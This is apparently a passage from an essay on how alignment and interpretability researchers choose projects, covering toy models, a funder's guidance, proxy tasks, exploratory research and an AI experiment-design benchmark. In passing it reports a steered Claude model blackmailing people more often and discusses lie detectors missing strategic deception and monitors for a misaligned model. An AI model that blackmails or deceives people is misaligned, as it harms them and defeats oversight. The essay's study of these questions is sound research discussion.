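Nanda had warned about this kind of gap in an earlier interview. He said that people who come to alignment through theoretical arguments like to form elegant hypotheses with toy models, and that some write very detailed proposals that never include a check on the real language models they care about. He called this a crucial mistake because real models are messy. Researchers can easily address this at the planning stage by stating in the proposal which large model they will examine and what they expect to find there.

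A similar concern appears in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier dialogue between researchers. One sceptical participant thought a project should have either some way of showing improvement on a task or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful, but didn't think every project needs a plan that leads all the way to safety. The sceptics also advised against repeating mediocre explanations on bigger models.

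Their reason was that a mediocre explanation of a large model may cover only the parts that a small model shares. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a crude baseline at predicting text. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes something no better than GPT-3.5, so it could leave out everything that makes the larger model dangerous. The best explanation they discussed, of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, accounted for 77% of what the head contributes, or 30–40% in a more specific version. Another participant thought 98% was too much to ask, because large models differ from small ones mostly in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. If that is right, researchers don't need a nearly complete explanation before scaling up, but they need to choose a test on which the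 large model does something the small one can't.

### What a funder asked for

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025), a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced plans to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months. *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide for applicants, describes 21 research areas. A star marks areas the funder especially wanted, and a dagger marks areas where it would set a high bar. Toy models for interpretability have neither mark.

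Applicants could propose two kinds of toy project. Those who wanted to explain something puzzling about large language models had to say exactly what it was and why it mattered. Those who wanted to reverse-engineer a toy network for its own sake had to choose one simple enough to work out but likely to teach people something new about networks. The guide praises the modular-addition study for the research it inspired but warns that the field may fit its methods too closely to that network and similar ones. It therefore calls for a wider range of examples, such as networks that carry out logical operations or update beliefs as evidence arrives.

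A check on large models appears only under "nice-to-have". Projects of the first kind should aim to connect to language models eventually, and toys of the second kind should be related to them in some way. Nanda or Google DeepMind would want a stricter standard. This one allows a study whose relevance nobody can yet show, but it also allows the proposals Nanda complained about.

Open Philanthropy was much firmer about networks designed to be easier to interpret. Applicants could use toy models in early work, but they had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, because toy results can't show whether such a design helps in a language model. They also had to estimate one budget for learning whether the idea works at all and another for learning whether it can compete with existing designs. The guide says this topic has attracted more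 people than its tractability justifies, which is close to the opposite of the usual streetlight complaint that researchers favor tractable problems.

Requiring two budgets makes applicants think about scaling up before they have a result to be excited about. But the minimum is low. A model with 70 million parameters was tiny even in 2025, so an applicant could meet the requirement and still know little about frontier models. Applicants working on one of the starred topics, using a model's internals to solve practical problems, instead had to compare their methods with the strongest ones that ignore the internals. The guide describes only what applicants had to promise, and a funder learns more by checking afterwards whether they reached the larger model and what happened when they did.

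### When the measure takes over

Any proxy task gives researchers an incentive to do well on the task and forget the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning contains an open admission such as "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep asking how they could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when that happens. This advice works only if researchers are willing to criticise a measure on which they are doing well.

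*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a May 2026 blog post by Yogesh, makes a deeper version of the objection. Yogesh distinguishes between judging research by how well it helps us understand a model and judging it by how much it improves some measured result. When interpretability researchers are judged by measured results, they compete against people who don't have the extra work of dealing with a model's internals. Over time, the research that continues is whatever won these comparisons, even if it taught nobody anything about how models work, and people stop asking separately what they learned.

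His example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. He argues that they add little to understanding because they don't show which part of a model's activity led to which part of the description. He also expects them to fail as monitors because they can describe thoughts the model didn't have. The second criticism seems too strong, since AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with these tools than without them. The first is fair, and a score on an auditing task wouldn't reveal that kind of weakness.

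Google DeepMind can answer that its proxy tasks include making predictions, which directly rewards understanding. But a prediction about one prompt is easier to test than a general theory, so researchers who need a result in two weeks will tend to choose the prediction. Nanda describes filtering possible projects by importance, then by whether interpretability researchers are well placed to do them, and then by whether they can be studied on today's models. The last filter favours problems that are easier to study, so the rules have a streetlight effect of their own. Nanda defends this filter on the grounds that today's models display far more of the behaviour that worries people than those of a year earlier, so it excludes less than it used to. Where no good proxy exists, his team usually prefers to wait until models improve. Waiting is sensible if better models will make the important problems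 possible to study, but dangerous if some problems become visible only when it is too late to solve them.

### Discoveries without a plan

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo made the most fundamental objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He thinks that reasoning about impact and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Requiring a safety goal at the start would have ruled out both men's work.

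Ngo wants more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether it had solved the problem. He contrasts this with engineering that might reduce the risk but relies on luck. One commenter replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from this kind of engineering, so anyone who thinks it could be enough should favour it. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and no procedure for choosing projects can settle that. Another commenter worried that researchers' curiosity had also produced powerful AI. Ngo answered that AI researchers in the early decades were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began to pursue measurable performance.

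The Google DeepMind team concedes that Ngo's kind of objection might be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. Their argument is only about what an additional researcher should work on. Most researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work, so the team expects the field to have too much of it already. This has the same form as the argument that an additional researcher should do foundational work because too few people do. Both arguments depend on how researchers currently divide their time, and there are no good figures on that.

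*Exploit or Explore?*, an economic study of structural biology laboratories, gives exploration some support. It simulated what would have happened if the laboratories had not explored new directions, and found that they would have published substantially less and received fewer citations. But alignment researchers, unlike those laboratories, often can't recognise a success, and papers and citations are poor measures of success if Wentworth is right about what the field rewards.

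Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic shows how exploration can work in interpretability. Google DeepMind describes the team as taking an interesting question and trying things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the steered model blackmailed people more often. Maximizing the blackmail rate would have been a terrible target, because the rate was what the researchers were trying to measure. Suppressing the model's stated awareness of being tested was not a sufficient target either. Several steering vectors did that without producing any blackmail, so the team had to explore further to find out what was happening.

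Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation in the model's activity seemed to track how fully the model was playing this character. That led to measurable questions, such as whether keeping the activity high along this direction would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task at the start. A two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended it after a month.

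Google DeepMind gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can be less strict. The team is among the first to look inside each new frontier model, where there is a lot to find, and its members have very good research taste. The first reason doesn't apply to work on toy models, because other researchers have already examined the well-known ones closely, and what remains to be found in them may have no counterpart elsewhere. The second is harder to use as a guide, because people with poor taste seldom know they have it. Google DeepMind suggests that anyone who has explored several times without confirming anything interesting should switch to projects with a fixed task for a while.

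### Machines that choose experiments

AI systems are beginning to make some of these decisions themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design experiments and draw conclusions from them once somebody has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the result, so the score doesn't depend on how well the first model programs. Each run gets 40 hours on one GPU.

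The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of speed, doubles about every 15 months.

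TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, the part of research taste that the streetlight complaint is about. Its tasks also have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. But the drop is in the expected direction, and alignment researchers usually work without a clear score.

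None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human submissions. Humans and AI models differed more clearly in how they judged whether a result was real. The people behind the strongest human runs first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A researcher who skips this step will sometimes scale up an idea that never worked even in the toy problem.

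Models can also predict results before anyone runs the experiment, which takes fewer resources than any other screening test. Given a task, a description of the next experiment and the earlier scores, the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around 2030. In another test, researchers made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, much as Google DeepMind asks people to set a deadline beforehand. It appeared to use computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the data are also consistent with no improvement.

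In the earlier screening example, if AI made toy experiments free but changed nothing else, the cost of a success would fall from 600 to 575. If AI also cut the cost of each large test by a factor of 2.3, the cost of a success would fall to 250. TasteVal can't show that AI would make large tests cheaper, because its tasks are themselves toy versions of frontier research, chosen to run on one GPU and, in most cases, to return a score within ten minutes.
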